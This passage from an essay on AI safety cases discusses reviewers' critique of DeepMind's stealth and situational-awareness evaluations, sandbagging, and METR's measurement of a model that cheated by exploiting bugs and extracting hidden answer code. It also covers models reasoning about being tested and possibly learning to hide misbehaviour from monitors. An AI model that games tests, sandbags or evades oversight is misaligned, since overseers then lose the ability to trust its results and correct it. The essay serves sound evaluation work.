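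They praised the argument's clarity and called the evaluations thoughtful. They also commended DeepMind for publishing the evaluations. They found the case unusually open about its reliance on those evaluations and about possible defeaters.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research, and they applied the standard for a deployment decision. That standard is demanding for a research paper, though the model card (the summary DeepMind published with the model) does cite the safety case. The reviewers argued that the case didn't justify its conclusion as strongly as DeepMind had stated it, but they did not try to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

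### Objections to the evaluations

The reviewers objected that the eleven situational-awareness tasks amount to about three distinct tests, much as forty images of one pedestrian may amount to a single test. In nine of the tasks, the model has to realise that it must change a configuration file to finish its work. The other two involve repairing a tool and reading logs. Nine similar tasks measure one skill more reliably than a single task would, but they don't do the same for the three components in DeepMind's own account of situational awareness. Each task also runs in a single session, so the suite can't detect awareness that builds up as a model accumulates memory.

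The reviewers also questioned the strength of the stealth results. They found two of the five evaluations informative. One requires the model to remove the traces of its actions, and the other requires it to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor doesn't detect it. A third requires long-term strategy, so a model could fail it through poor planning. The remaining two, on patterns of oversight and on influencing human decisions, provide little evidence about stealth in particular.

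To weigh all this, the reviewers compared how likely each result would be if the claim were true and if it were false, as Bloomfield and Rushby suggest. They gave their answers in words:

| Claim | Support for the stealth claim | Support for the situational-awareness claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model does badly on the tasks | Moderate | Moderate |
| The tasks capture the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
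| The model lacks that ability in real use | Weak | Weak |

As with perception, most of the doubt concerns the step from the tasks to real use.

Putting numbers on these judgements proved less helpful. The reviewers left likelihood ratios out of their main findings because the inputs would have been highly subjective, the results overlapped, and the main disputes were about what the tasks measured. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued having to examine it from several angles but found the outputs "not directly useful". The review's verbal ratings were also inconsistent, with the two weakest stealth evaluations treated as nearly uninformative in one appendix and as weak evidence against DeepMind's claim in another.

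A more basic problem is that a model might deliberately do badly on a test, which is called *sandbagging*. DeepMind itself listed this as a limitation, but the reviewers objected that the case still treats the results as valid, with no argument or technique to rule sandbagging out. They also objected that the evaluations record only actions, so they can't distinguish a model that is unaware of its situation from one that is aware and chooses not to act. DeepMind did not examine the model's internal workings to find out.

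A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the model might have failed on purpose. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model without the ability fails a task 95% of the time, and a model that has the ability and tries its best fails 5% of the time. A failure then raises an assessor's confidence that the ability is missing from 50% to 95%. If half of all capable models would fail on purpose, a capable model fails about 52% of the time, and the same result raises confidence only to 64%. Even a flawless set of tasks could not raise confidence above 67%, because half of the capable models would fail every one.

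The figure of one half is arbitrary and probably far too high for a weak model. To sandbag, a model has to recognise a test and hide what it can do. These are roughly the abilities DeepMind was testing for, so the results are less trustworthy the closer a model is to having them.

The reviewers also objected that testing alone can't provide enough assurance against severe harms, because safety engineers typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion. The reviewers don't say what unit of use this figure refers to or derive it for a model that a company uses internally. An inability claim also differs from a claim about a failure rate. If a model can't do something, it won't do it however long it runs, just as a program without faults stays safe. But failure on a set of tasks is weak evidence for such an absolute claim, and the evidence goes out of date as developers improve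 planning and other skills that stealth also requires. DeepMind limited its case to immediate successors within four months.

The remaining objection, which would apply even to much better tests, is that DeepMind gave no argument that behavioural evaluations are a sufficient type of evidence for a conclusion of this kind. In established industries, engineers combine testing with formal analysis, operating experience, the reasoning behind the design and checks on the organisation. Some of this evidence is hardly available for a large language model, because nobody designed its individual weights for a purpose, but developers can still use operating records and checks on the organisation. The reviewers don't say which combination would have been enough, so they face the same lack of agreed methods as the developers they criticise.

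### Scoring a model that cheats

Sometimes the measurement itself depends on a convention. METR, a research group, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rates and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

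| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

An invented example shows why the values differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those attempts are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. Its 50% time horizon is then below, equal to or above 20 hours, respectively.

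The right rule for scoring cheating depends on the claim. If a customer wants to know how much honest work the model can do, it makes sense to count cheating as failure. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the same rule is the least cautious of the three, because it treats a model that cheated as one that couldn't have solved the task and ignores the skill involved in finding the exploit. But counting every exploit as a success isn't credible either, because finding a leaked answer doesn't show that a model could do weeks of work. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

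Other choices affect the result too. A correction to METR's statistical model, which METR discussed in March 2026, lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In January, METR reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Scoring is harder when a task has no answer that a computer can check. In November 2026, METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that one of these tasks required models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's own researchers reviewed the designs and found none useful. Their verdict may well be fair, but it means that the measurement now depends partly on expert judgement.

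Critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges, including automatic scoring and the absence of other agents to work or compete with. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from data published by OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in those companies' everyday research than on benchmarks. Both suggest that the benchmark overstates how useful models are. For an inability claim, however, understating what a model can do is the more dangerous error, and a model's poor record in messy office work doesn't rule it out.

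METR still said it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol would make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so the conclusion relied on expert judgement where the measurement was insufficient. The conclusion may well be right, but outsiders can't check all of it. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR says the company's review did not change any.

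Giving reviewers more access doesn't fully solve this problem. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw much more confidential evidence than DeepMind's reviewers did. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them.

### From pedestrian detectors to language models

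An assessor can ask many of the same questions about a general-purpose model as about a pedestrian detector, such as what a result measures, whether several tests share a weakness, and what would have to be true for the result to carry over to real use. An undefined term such as "severe harm" causes the same problem as a missing acceptance criterion, because nobody can say how much evidence is enough.

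The operational design domain is much harder to transfer to a general-purpose model. SMIRK's developers could describe theirs in a sentence. DeepMind's case covers "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether this meant DeepMind alone or all of Google and its roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind could easily have clarified this, but it could not have listed everything those employees might ask the model to do or every tool somebody might later connect to it.

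Without a bounded domain, there is no stable operational profile either. Road traffic changes slowly enough for last year's records to be a reasonable guide, but people change what they ask of a language model as soon as they discover it can do something new. An agent also partly determines its own inputs by choosing which files to open. A scheming model would add a further difficulty, because its failures would be concentrated when oversight was weakest, and a sample of ordinary use might contain no such moments.

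A language model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently for that reason. This has no real equivalent in perception, where a pedestrian detector may do better in a simulator than on the road, but only because the images differ. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. This doesn't show that the model held back, and METR doesn't claim that it did. But it does mean that developers can no longer assume a model behaves in use as it does in tests, and this doubt affects every behavioural result in a safety case.

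Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A clean test result could therefore come from a safe model or from one that hides its misbehaviour well. METR thinks evaluators can't tell which from a traditional pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

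Developers can avoid part of the problem by making claims about the model's surroundings, much as engineers can limit ghost braking with a short conventional program. A developer could block an agent's access to the internet and require a person to approve any change to the software that monitors the agent. Security engineers can test these barriers by familiar methods, though a capable model may find a weakness they missed, and a tired employee may approve a change without reading it. Such a safety case has to state who approves what, how quickly they can intervene and how often they catch a planted mistake. DeepMind's case also relied on human oversight, but the reviewers found that it described this only in the abstract.
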